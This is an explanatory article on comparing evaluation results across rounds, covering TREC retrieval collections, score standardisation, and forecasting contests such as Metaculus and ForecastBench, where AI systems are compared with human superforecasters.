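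With these assumptions, it is better to keep the same anchors if there are fewer than about 155 and to replace them if there are more. A small set is so imprecise that chaining the links adds more error than the leaks do. The faster the anchors leak, the lower this threshold would be.

If batch B links two rounds and leaks badly enough to add 5 points, every later comparison between rounds before and after that link is wrong by 5 points. Organisers can check for leaks by using each batch in three rounds. Neighbouring rounds then share an older batch and a newer one, and a leak should make the gain on the older batch look larger than the gain on the newer one. However, detecting a 5-point leak at twice the standard error requires about 512 items per batch.

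Few contests have the resources to do this. If the organisers replace anchors in batches of 400, most rounds contain 800 anchors, half of them new, in addition to any items for the ranking.

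## Information retrieval: comparing through systems instead of questions

TREC publishes its topics and answers after each round, so it has no secret topics to reuse. Researchers can still compare rounds because old search programs usually still run. They can test last year's program on this year's topics, and vice versa.

### How TREC builds a test

In TREC's main search task of the 1990s, the assessors who judged the documents also wrote the topics. According to Voorhees and Harman, in *The Text Retrieval Conferences (TRECs)*, each assessor came to NIST with ideas and looked at about 100 documents per idea to estimate how many relevant ones there were. NIST then picked 50 topics with a reasonable range of estimates. Entrants searched the documents for all 50 topics and submitted *runs*. A run is one system's output for a round, made up of a ranked list of documents for each topic.

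NIST merged the top documents from many runs into a *pool*, and the assessors judged only the documents in it. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) gives the figures for TREC-8, the 1999 round. The collection had about 525,000 documents, and 41 participants submitted 129 runs. NIST pooled the top 100 documents for each topic from 71 of those runs. A pool could have held up to 7,100 documents, but because the runs overlapped, the average was 1,737.

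The assessors found 4,728 relevant documents, or about 95 per topic. A random sample the size of the average pool would be expected to contain about a third of one relevant document.

TREC counts every unjudged document as irrelevant. Its most common score is *average precision*, which is higher when a system ranks relevant documents nearer the top. Suppose a topic has three relevant documents, and a system ranks one first and another fourth but misses the third. At the first relevant document, 100% of the documents ranked so far are relevant. At the second, 50% are. The missed document counts as zero, so the average is 0.5. A system's overall score is the mean of its average precision over all topics.

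TREC releases its collections, so each test is secret only the first time it is used. A later system can be run on an old test, but its developers may have studied the answers. Running an old system on a new test avoids this problem, because the topics did not exist when the system's developers stopped work.

### Frozen copies of one search engine

An *anchor system* is one that evaluators run unchanged on the items of two or more rounds to compare the rounds. It serves the same purpose as the anchor items in school exams, but the system stays the same instead of the questions.

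The best-known example is SMART, a search engine from Cornell University. Its developers kept a frozen copy of each year's version and ran every version on every year's test. Voorhees and Harman report that the 1998 version scored markedly higher than the 1992 version on each of the first seven tests. Effectiveness roughly doubled over that period, so an engine that put three good documents in its top ten in 1992 would put about six there in 1998 for the same search.

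The raw scores gave a very different impression. Sparck Jones (1999), in *Summary Performance Comparisons TREC-2 Through TREC-8*, tracked what share of the first 30 documents a system returned were relevant. The best automatic systems reached at least 60% in 1994, 30 to 35% in 1996 and 1997, and 40 to 45% in 1998 and 1999.

The topics had changed in the meantime. Their average length fell from 131 words in 1993 to 16 in 1995, and was 52 in 1999. The earliest topics also came with lists of related concepts, which gave a search engine many more useful words to match.

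All versions of SMART were run on the same tests, so this shift in difficulty affected all of them and does not explain the gain. Familiarity with the old topics does not explain it either. The developers of the 1998 version had years to study the 1992 answers, but that version also scored higher on the 1998 test, whose topics nobody had seen. Each version may still suit the topics of its own time. An engine built for topics of 100 words may do badly on short ones for reasons that have little to do with its general quality.

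SMART was only one system, but Voorhees considers it representative because its results followed the same trend as those of other entrants. Harman and Buckley (2009), in *Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop*, point out that SMART, like the other systems, had stopped improving much by 1998. Researchers had turned to newer tasks and had run out of techniques that helped on most topics, because changes that improved one search tended to worsen another.

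TREC could in principle have rated each topic's difficulty in advance, as CASP did with proteins, but this is hard because difficulty depends on how the topic, documents and system interact. Harman and Buckley note that difficulty does not correlate even with the number of relevant documents. Mark Rorvig tried a measure based on the topics alone, described in NIST's *Proceedings* (1999). Scores tended to be lower in years when the topics were more widely scattered on a map of their similarity, but his comparison covered only three of the rounds.

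### Scoring against a reference group

A frozen system can also show how hard each separate topic is. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Score standardization for inter-collection comparison of retrieval systems*, use a group of reference systems for this and convert every score as follows:

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

Here *x* is a system's score on a topic, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reference systems' scores on that topic. A result of 0 means the system scored the same as the reference mean, and 1 means it scored one standard deviation higher.

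Take an easy topic, on which the reference systems average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a hard one, on which they average 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two new systems try both:

| | Easy topic | Hard topic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X, raw score | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| System Y, raw score | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.425 |
| System X, standardised | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| System Y, standardised | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

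System X has the higher raw average because scores on the easy topic vary more and so have more influence on it. After standardisation, System Y is ahead. Its lead of 0.10 on the hard topic is more impressive than X's lead of 0.15 on the easy one, because the reference systems all had similarly low scores on the hard topic.

The formula can give extreme values when the reference systems all score close to zero on a topic. If they average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.005, a system that scores 0.10 gets a standardised score of 18, and this single topic outweighs the rest. Webber and colleagues therefore replace each standardised score with the share of a normal distribution that lies below it. A standardised score of 0 becomes 0.5, 1.5 becomes 0.93, and 18 becomes almost exactly 1.

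### When the reference group improves too

Standardised scores measure a system's standing relative to a reference group, so the choice of group determines whether they can show progress. Suppose one year's entrants average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the best scores 0.55. Five years later, the topics are just as hard and every entrant has gained 0.10, so the average is 0.50 and the best score is 0.65. If the organisers use each year's own entrants as the reference group, the best system gets a standardised score of 1.5 both times, which doesn't reflect the 0.10 gain.

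If the organisers run the original systems again instead, those still average 0.40, and the new best system gets a standardised score of 2.5. This also works if the topics have become harder. Suppose every system scores 0.10 lower than it would have on the old topics. The new best system gets 0.55, the same raw score as five years earlier, but the original systems average only 0.30, so its standardised score is again 2.5. To measure progress, the organisers therefore have to run the same old systems every year.

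Urbano, De Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *A New Perspective on Score Standardization*, refined the conversion to a scale from 0 to 1. The earlier conversion assumed that scores on a topic follow a normal distribution, but real scores often don't. They drop that assumption and use the fraction of reference systems that a system matches or beats on the topic. A system that does at least as well as 18 of 20 reference systems gets 0.9.

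They tested the idea on two TREC collections by repeatedly drawing pairs of topic sets with no topic in common, as if each set came from a different round. The two rankings generally agreed better with standardised scores than with raw ones. Standardising also made statistical tests about twice as likely to detect a difference between one system on one set and a different system on the other, without producing extra false alarms when a system was compared with itself. The counting method usually did best.

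Both sets in this experiment came from the same stock of topics, and the same systems served as references for both. The experiment therefore shows that standardisation reduces the effect of which topics happen to be chosen, but it does not test what happens when organisers make topics harder or when old systems are missing.

Urbano and colleagues recommend using the best current systems as references, and suggest a round's own entrants as a good choice. This is sensible for ranking systems within a round, but it hides progress over time.

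As reference systems age, a bounded scale also becomes worse at separating the best new systems. Under the counting method, every system that beats all the references gets 1, however large its lead. The normal conversion is only slightly better. In the example, it turns the best system's 2.5 into 0.994, and a further gain of the same size over the original entrants would raise that only to 0.9998. Organisers can keep the unbounded scores, or they can add newer reference systems and run them alongside the old ones for a round. Each handover adds some error, as with batches of anchor items, and somebody has to keep the old systems working, which is harder with commercial AI models that companies withdraw.

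### Ten years of gains that did not add up

Once TREC has published a collection, anyone can use it to show that a new method works. In *Improvements that don't add up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) examined a decade of such results. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, but they found little evidence that search had improved overall.

In a companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues collected the scores from 108 papers published at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. The scores on TREC's main search tests showed no upward trend. Many of the 2008 results were below the median of the entries in the original contests. Only three papers beat the best automatic run from the contest whose topics they used.

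The papers could all report gains because they compared their methods with weak baselines. Suppose five teams each start from an ordinary system that scores 0.20 and add a different technique that raises it to 0.22. Each team reports a 10% improvement. If the gains compounded, the five techniques together would reach about 0.32. But if each new paper starts from 0.20, nobody learns whether the gains compound, and the best published score stays at 0.22.

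Better baselines were freely available. Terrier, a public search program, scored 0.248 on the 1998 test with standard techniques. That was higher than all but four of the results published since Terrier's release in 2005.

The original best runs may be an unfairly high bar, because the top entry among many is partly lucky. But the later researchers had an advantage too, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, because they could see the answers while they worked and the original entrants could not. If tuning to public answers had inflated scores much, the later results should have been well above the contest scores. The gains were inflated mainly because researchers chose weak baselines, which they could have done with new or secret topics too.

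The public collections also made the lack of progress visible, because their topics stayed the same. Published scores kept rising on one collection, for a 2003 task of finding key web pages, so this kind of survey can detect progress where it occurs. But researchers rarely made such comparisons themselves. The 108 papers used 83 different test collections, many of them home-made subsets or mixtures of the official ones.

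### Judging a 1999 test again

An old test can also become unfair to new systems. If a new kind of search engine finds relevant documents that nobody judged in 1999, TREC's scoring counts them as mistakes. Many researchers expected this problem with neural search engines, which can match a question to a document that uses different words.

Voorhees and colleagues tested this on TREC-8. They made five new runs, three with neural systems and two with BM25, a standard formula from the 1990s that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. They pooled the top 50 documents from these runs and from 52 of the original runs that NIST had not pooled in 1999. The pool included 3,842 documents that nobody had judged. TREC assessors read these without knowing which systems had found them.

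Only 158 of these documents, or 4%, were relevant, and 18 of the 50 topics had no new relevant documents. No run gained more than 23 relevant documents, which is less than one for every two topics.

The team ranked all 134 runs using the old judgments, then again with the new ones added. They compared the two with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For average precision, τ was 0.993, so only about 30 of the 8,911 pairs of runs changed order.

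| Run | Old score | Old rank | New score | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best run with human help | 0.4692 | 1 | 0.4587 | 1 |
| Best automatic run of 1999 | 0.3303 | 11 | 0.3262 | 11 |
| Best of the three neural runs | 0.2728 | 52 | 0.2721 | 51 |
| BM25 | 0.2515 | 76 | 0.2497 | 74 |

A test from 1999 can therefore still serve as a fixed scale for comparing systems more than 20 years apart. Individual topics are less reliable. On one topic, a few newly judged documents moved a neural run up 53 places, although its score only rose from 0.002 to 0.019.

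The neural runs were not very strong. The team had trained the systems on a different collection and ran each one once, without tuning. Two did worse than BM25. A better neural system might find more unjudged documents, but its score would be unfair only if it found many of them and ranked them above most of the known ones. Voorhees and colleagues think this is unlikely.

They also credit the people who searched by hand in 1999, who found 1,131 relevant documents that no automatic system had put in the pools. The new runs would have recovered fewer than 100 of these. A collection with shallower pools or without such searchers might not have lasted as well.

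The study checked whether the judgments were complete enough, using systems whose developers had not tuned them to the answers. It does not settle whether old public tests are safe from contamination. TREC-8's topics and judgments have been public for more than two decades, so a recent language model may well have seen them in training, and new judgments cannot correct for that.

### When almost everything is relevant

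The Deep Learning track, one of TREC's separate tasks, had the opposite problem. Voorhees explains in *What Gets Measured Gets Done* that this contest for neural search engines produced good reusable collections in 2019 and 2020 but not in 2021. Assessors judged the top ten documents from each run, and a program then used their judgments to suggest more documents that were likely to be relevant.

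In 2021 the document set was 3.7 times as large as before. For 40 of the 57 topics, more than half of the judged documents were relevant, whereas in TREC-8 only 5% of all judged documents were. The assessors ran out of time and money with many relevant documents still unjudged.

This harmed both uses of the test. Many entrants filled their top ten with relevant documents, so their scores were high and nearly equal, and small differences between them meant little. The scoring was unfair to later systems because assessors had left many relevant documents unjudged. A new engine might return ten relevant documents but score 0.6 because assessors had judged only six of them. An original entrant with eight relevant documents, all of them judged, would score 0.8.

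Growth in the document set also changes the test's difficulty. A larger set usually contains more relevant documents, so an unchanged system can fill its top ten with them more easily, and its score rises even if the topics stay the same.

Some TREC tasks have kept the topics and changed the documents. In the routing task of the 1990s, entrants received topics and examples of relevant documents in advance, then searched a set of new documents, much as a news-clipping service checks new articles against a standing request. Nobody can memorise which of the new documents are relevant, but they may contain more or fewer good matches than the previous set.

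TREC-COVID, a contest in searching COVID-19 research, ran in several rounds during the pandemic, while scientists kept publishing. Entrants could use the judgments from earlier rounds to improve their searches, so a better score in a later round partly reflected that help. The finished collection was still an excellent test for later systems by all of NIST's checks. It had about 69,000 judgments, and for some topics assessors had read almost 1% of all the documents, compared with an average of 0.3% in TREC-8.

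### TREC's 2025 round

Recent tracks keep some parts of a test and replace others. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which systems search a collection and write an answer with citations. The track kept its documents from 2024 but replaced short queries with requests of several sentences, which the organisers generated automatically from groups of related queries. The change makes the test more like current use of AI search tools, but it also means that a fall in scores from 2024 would be weak evidence that the systems had got worse.

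Half of the product search track's 100 test queries in 2025 were especially hard ones from the 2024 test, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Product Search and Recommendation Track* (2026). These repeated queries could link the two rounds, but only weakly. Entrants received some of the difficult 2024 queries as training material. Also, if organisers choose queries because systems scored badly on them, some of those low scores will have been bad luck, so later scores should rise a little even without progress.

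The source of the questions also affects the rankings. In a track on finding a film or other item that the user only half remembers, organisers used real questions, AI-written questions and questions written by people at NIST. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (2026) reports a Kendall's τ of 0.85 between the rankings on the real film questions and the AI-written ones, but only 0.70 between those on the real and the NIST questions. At 0.70, about one pair of systems in seven is ranked in the opposite order. An anchor system's score would therefore also depend on which kind of question the organisers used that year.

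AI models may also replace some of the assessors, which would change the scoring between rounds. Upadhyay and colleagues combine human and automatic judgments, and their track now has a separate task in which entrants' systems judge relevance. Voorhees had a language model judge about 80,000 documents from TREC-8. The resulting ranking of systems correlated with the original at τ = 0.88, but some runs made with human help moved a great deal, and one fell 74 places out of 129. In earlier experiments, human assessors had also disagreed about individual documents, but the rankings had stayed stable. If TREC changed from human to AI assessors, it would need to judge some old runs both ways before comparing new scores with old ones.

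BM25 is the closest thing TREC has to a permanent anchor system. The organisers of the Tip-of-the-Tongue track ran it as a baseline in 2025, and anyone can run it on any of the old collections. If every track used it with the same settings each year, readers would have an easy way to check whether topics had become harder. But one system cannot provide the standard deviation that score standardisation needs. BM25 also depends on matching words, so topics that use different words from the documents would look harder than they are for a neural search engine.

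## Forecasting tournaments: separating skill from easy questions

A forecasting contest asks about events that have not happened yet, such as an election or an interest-rate decision, so there are no answers to leak before entries close. Insiders are a partial exception, as when a company's staff know its sales before it publishes them. Paleka and colleagues call testing on future events the ideal way to evaluate a forecasting system.

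The difficulty of such a test is especially hard to keep constant. Organisers cannot ask a question again once the event is over, and they cannot make one year as eventful as the last. A forecaster who always predicts that governments will survive and ceasefires will hold is nearly always right in a calm year but does badly in a turbulent one, when better forecasters also score lower.

### How easy questions flatter a forecaster

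The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is *strictly proper*, which means forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe.

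If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *f*, the expected score is:

expected Brier score = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second depends only on the question, and even a perfect forecaster cannot avoid it. Take one question about whether a stable government will fall this month, with a true probability of 5%, and another about a close election, with a true probability of 50%:

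| Expected Brier score | Government falls (5%) | Close election (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecaster | 0.048 | 0.250 |
| Forecaster who is 15 points too high | 0.070 | 0.273 |

On either question, the perfect forecaster leads by about 0.02. But if the perfect forecaster answers only the election question and the worse forecaster answers only the government question, the worse forecaster appears to win by 0.18. Organisers cannot subtract the second term, because they see whether the event happened but not its true probability.

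In real contests, too, scores vary far more with the question than with the forecaster. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) attributes 62% of the variation in performance to question difficulty. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) tested seven AI models on three sets of 40 questions. Differences between questions explained 61 to 87% of the variation in Brier scores, and differences between models explained 0.8 to 7.5%. The range for models is rough because only seven were tested.

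In one of the three sets, questions accounted for 77% of the variation and models for 3.2%. With those shares, if two models answered separate random samples of 100 questions, chance would typically change the gap between their scores by more than half of a typical true gap. If both answered the same 100 questions, the change would be about a quarter of a typical true gap.

### The intelligence agencies' tournament

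The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical events, mostly between a month and a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill someone in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. Its most accurate members became known as *superforecasters*.

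IARPA's organisers limited differences in difficulty by choosing questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%. Difficulty still varied widely within that range, since a perfect forecaster would expect a squared error of 0.09 at 10% or 90% and 0.25 at 50%. Competitors also made a new forecast each day a question was open, and the last days are usually easier than the first.

The tournament used Brier's original formula, which adds the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", so its scores are twice as high as on the scale used here. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a score of 0.32 was about average in the tournament, and the best superforecasters scored close to 0.13. Converted to our scale, those scores are 0.16 and about 0.065. Someone who overlooked the change of formula would conclude that the superforecasters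 who later scored between 0.08 and 0.09 on a different test had greatly improved.

Researchers can remove much of the difference in difficulty between questions by comparing each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts a small crowd's Brier score from each forecast's own score, taking the median of the previous 11 forecasts by different people as the crowd's forecast. The result shows which forecasters did better than the crowd but, as with TREC's reference systems, it does not show their progress if the crowd improves at the same rate.

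### Metaculus's contests between people and AI

Since the third quarter of 2024, the forecasting website Metaculus has compared AI forecasters (bots) with its team of professional forecasters (Pros). The main contest was quarterly at first. It now runs every four months, with a smaller one every two weeks, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026).

In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and ten Pro forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It then compared the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. It chose those bots by their results on the other questions, so a bot could not get into the team through lucky guesses on the 99.

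In the table, 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The figures through spring come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring results*, and the summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bots against Pros | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
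| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | Not significantly different from 0 |

Both teams answer the same questions, so a hard season cannot by itself put one team ahead. The Pros also provide a common baseline for comparing seasons, as long as their skill stays the same. But an easy season can shrink the gap, because both teams give similar, confident forecasts. The ranges imply that the standard deviation of the teams' difference on a single question fell from about 42 in the second quarter of 2025 to 18 in spring 2026. Either better bots or easier questions would produce this drop.

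Rankings within a season help separate the two explanations. Metaculus runs its own bots, which use the latest models with nearly the same simple prompt each time. In every earlier tournament, at least one of these bots finished in the top ten, but none did in spring 2026. Outside developers' bots therefore improved relative to the simple ones, which easier questions alone would not explain. Individual Pros took nine of the top ten places in the spring ranking of people and bots, and six in the summer.

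The mix of questions also affects the result. In spring, the bots trailed by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions but led by 3.5 on questions that asked for a number, though there were only 21 of these. With equal shares of the two types, the bots would have finished slightly ahead. Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* adds that questions are often related, such as those on infection rates in several countries, so 99 questions may contain less information than 99 unrelated ones would.

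Bots also do well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete directly with people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems.

### ForecastBench's questions

ForecastBench, the automated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), now asks 500 questions every two weeks, half as many as in its original design. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe two kinds:

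- *Market questions* come from four forecasting platforms: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.
- *Dataset questions* come from templates that a program fills in with data on armed conflict, economics, share prices and facts from Wikipedia. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later.

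Each round has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. Systems give one forecast for each market question and up to eight, for different dates, for each dataset question. The two kinds count equally towards the overall score. New systems appear on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because the organisers found that rankings are unreliable before then.

ForecastBench at first ranked entrants by their ordinary Brier scores. This was fair when everyone had answered the same questions, but not once new models were answering later ones. The organisers therefore switched to a difficulty-adjusted score, which treats each result as the sum of three parts:

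Brier score = forecaster effect + question effect + chance

A computer estimates all the effects together by finding the values that best fit the results. The adjusted score is the original score minus the question effect, averaged over the questions. Item response theory does something similar for tests with right and wrong answers.

### Linking forecasters who share no questions

Suppose Ana answered a set of questions in 2024 and Carla answered a different set in 2026. Ben answered both sets. These are their average Brier scores:

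| | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.10 | – |
| Ben | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Carla | – | 0.05 |

Carla's score is half of Ana's, so she looks much better. Ben's scores reverse this:

1. Ben went from 0.16 to 0.08. If his ability did not change, the 2026 questions were easier by 0.08.
2. On the 2024 questions, Ana beat Ben by 0.06.
3. On the 2026 questions, Carla beat Ben by 0.03.
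4. Ana is therefore better than Carla by 0.03, and would have scored about 0.02 on the 2026 questions.

Without Ben there are two scores and four unknowns, namely two forecaster effects and two question effects. Any assumption about difficulty fits the data perfectly:

| Assumed change in 2026 | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| No change in difficulty | Carla is better by 0.05 |
| Easier by 0.05 | They are equally good |
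| Easier by 0.08 | Ana is better by 0.03 |

If the forecasters in a contest fall into two groups with no questions in common, the method can rank people within each group but cannot compare the groups, however many questions each group answers.

A chain of forecasters can also link two who share no questions, as long as each forecaster in the chain shares some questions with the next. ForecastBench relies on such chains for dataset questions. The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, before most of today's models existed, so models from the years between have to connect the superforecasters to the newer models.

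This calculation assumes that Ben's skill stayed the same, which may not be true. An AI model gets worse at forecasting current events as its training cutoff gets older. Suppose Ben is an AI model and ageing made his 2026 score worse by 0.02. The 2026 questions were then easier by 0.10 instead of 0.08, and Ana's real lead over Carla is 0.05. When the forecaster used to link two years gets worse with age, later questions look harder than they are, and newer entrants look better than they are. ForecastBench limits this problem by excluding models from its difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

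*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's code and data, reports that FRI tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ability it knew. The adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

### The Brier Index

Since March 2026 ForecastBench has reported its results as a *Brier Index*:

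Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always says 50% gets 50. A Brier score of 0.09 becomes 70, but this does not mean the forecaster was right 70% of the time. Someone who said 51% for every event that happened and 49% for every event that did not would favor the correct outcome every time but get an index of only 51.

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first claimed in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the index was strictly proper, but corrected this after readers objected. On a single event with a 70% chance, a forecaster who honestly reports 70% expects an index of 58, while one who reports 100% expects 70. With hundreds of questions, the advantage of exaggerating almost disappears because ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before taking the square root.

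The rankings stayed the same on the new scale, but the predicted date when AI systems would catch up with superforecasters changed. Kučinskas and colleagues extended a straight line through the best AI results and got March 2027 on the Brier score and May 2027 on the index.

Two ForecastBench rounds from late 2025 show how uncertain a link through a single entrant can be. The company xAI entered its Grok 4.20 only in the round of 26 October and got an index of 70.5. Lightning Rod Labs entered Foresight-32B only in the round of 9 November and got 69.3. Murphy gives scores in both rounds for three other entrants: Murphy's own system, BLF; a system from the company Cassi AI; and a simple baseline that uses market prices and historical frequencies. Each can serve as the link:

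| Link | 26 October | 9 November | Grok's estimated lead over Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.2 |
| BLF | 71.9 | 74.9 | 4.2 |
| Cassi | 71.0 | 70.8 | 1.0 |
| Simple baseline | 69.0 | 70.8 | 3.0 |

Grok leads in every case, but by anywhere from 1.0 to 4.2 points. Which round appears easier also depends on the link. ForecastBench reduces this kind of error by estimating difficulty from many models at once.

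### Using the market price as the link

For market questions, the platform's price gives all entrants a common reference. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar implies a probability of about 36%. On its main leaderboard, ForecastBench defines a market question's difficulty as the squared error of the probability implied by the price on the day forecasts were due. An entrant's adjusted score is therefore its Brier score minus the market's.

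According to Dominus, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on the 57 market questions from their round that had outcomes by August 2026. The market scored 0.1003 on the same questions, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. The index can only be calculated from a positive number, so ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its market questions, which was 0.0769. The sum is 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6.

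That average changes as more questions resolve, so indexes are comparable only if they come from the same day. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and their adjusted score had not changed. The average question in the pool had become harder, which lowered everyone's index.

### AI systems and superforecasters in 2026

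In October 2025 the superforecasters were clearly ahead, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues expected AI to catch up in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

AI systems probably reached parity with superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that Cassi's system led the AI entrants and was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had also probably reached parity. On dataset questions alone, a preliminary leaderboard ranked 17 AI entries above the superforecasters.

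On market questions, Cassi ranked above the superforecasters for the first time, and on 11 August it led by 76.6 to 75.6. In Dominus's analysis, the adjusted Brier scores were −0.0220 for Cassi (95% range −0.040 to −0.006) and −0.0173 for the superforecasters (−0.035 to −0.002). Ranges that overlap this much support parity but not a victory for AI, as FRI also says.

### Objections to the comparison

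Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the IARPA tournament and sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human scores come from one exercise in July 2024. The company's *Not So Fast* says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research from the original project found that teams do better. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that they had many questions and little time, and that each question had about eight forecasters, when the company would normally use at least 16.

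FRI accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replies that a round with the same design would only fix the problem until the new forecasts aged too. New forecasts would provide shared questions, so the comparison would no longer need a long chain of models. But they would still measure how superforecasters perform under ForecastBench's conditions, and that may be worse than the best people can do.

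The same company objects that AI systems can copy the market price, which ForecastBench includes in the prompt for market questions. This happens with GPT-4.5, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received and were identical to them in 26 of 122 cases. Cassi's system compares its own forecast with the price and reconsiders if they differ a lot, rather than simply copying the price. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that this step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

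FRI answers that, under the scoring rule, an entrant can rank above the market only by beating it. The market price in the prompt is also ten days old when forecasts are due. By Dominus's calculation, an entrant that submitted this price would get an index of 70.9, about five points below the superforecasters and Cassi. Copying therefore cannot explain their scores, though it may explain many others. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by submitting it unchanged.

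It is less certain that anyone beats the market. Of 527 entrants, Dominus found 442 significantly worse than the price and none significantly better after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Others had named these two before the analysis, so their results are less likely to be due to picking the luckiest of many entrants. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) found over 25 rounds that general-purpose models added almost no information to the price, while superforecasters added much more. The superforecasters had also seen the prices.

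A deeper problem is that the adjustment gives each question one difficulty for everyone, while people and machines may find different questions hard. Suppose that Ben and Carla in the earlier example are AI systems, Ana is a person, and the 2026 set has more questions that reward looking up data. The set might be easier by 0.08 for machines but only by 0.03 for people. Ana would then have scored 0.07 on it, worse than Carla's 0.05, and the earlier conclusion would be wrong.

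FRI agrees that machines may have an advantage on dataset questions and publishes separate results for dataset and market questions. Good Judgment adds that developers now know the templates and can train for them, whereas the superforecasters saw them for the first time. Some market questions have this problem too, such as those about goals scored or monthly temperatures.

Dominus checked a related assumption, that forecasters' errors rise as fast as the market's on hard questions. On average they rise only about two thirds as fast. If the market does 0.10 worse on one question than on another, forecasters do about 0.07 worse, so subtracting the full 0.10 rewards anyone who gets many hard questions. On the superforecasters' questions, though, the effect was only 0.0006, far too small to change the result. This check covers only market questions, and a new round in which people and machines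 answer the same questions would be a much better test of both kinds of question.

### Why tests on past events leak

Researchers can use the same questions for different forecasters and get results quickly by asking an AI system to forecast past events using only information available at the time. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that a system tested this way on the 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024 was indistinguishable from superforecasters. The question sets match, but the answers were no longer secret when the system was tested.

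Answers can leak in several ways. A model may have learned the outcome in training, and, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out, restricting its searches cannot remove that knowledge. The forecast date therefore has to fall after the model's training cutoff. A search engine may return an old page that someone has since updated. A market's closing date can also reveal the answer. If a market on whether a minister will resign by December closed in March, the minister probably resigned. *AIA Forecaster* guards against this by showing the system only the market's original closing date.

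Murphy's safeguards against leaks are unusually thorough. The search tool filters by date, a second AI model removes suspicious results, the data tools stop at the forecast date, and the system cannot open the pages that settle the questions. A later check found information from after the forecast date in 1.5% of the remaining search results. If the system reads 20 results per question and the leaks are spread randomly, about a quarter of the questions would have at least one leak, though most of these leaks may not reveal the answer.

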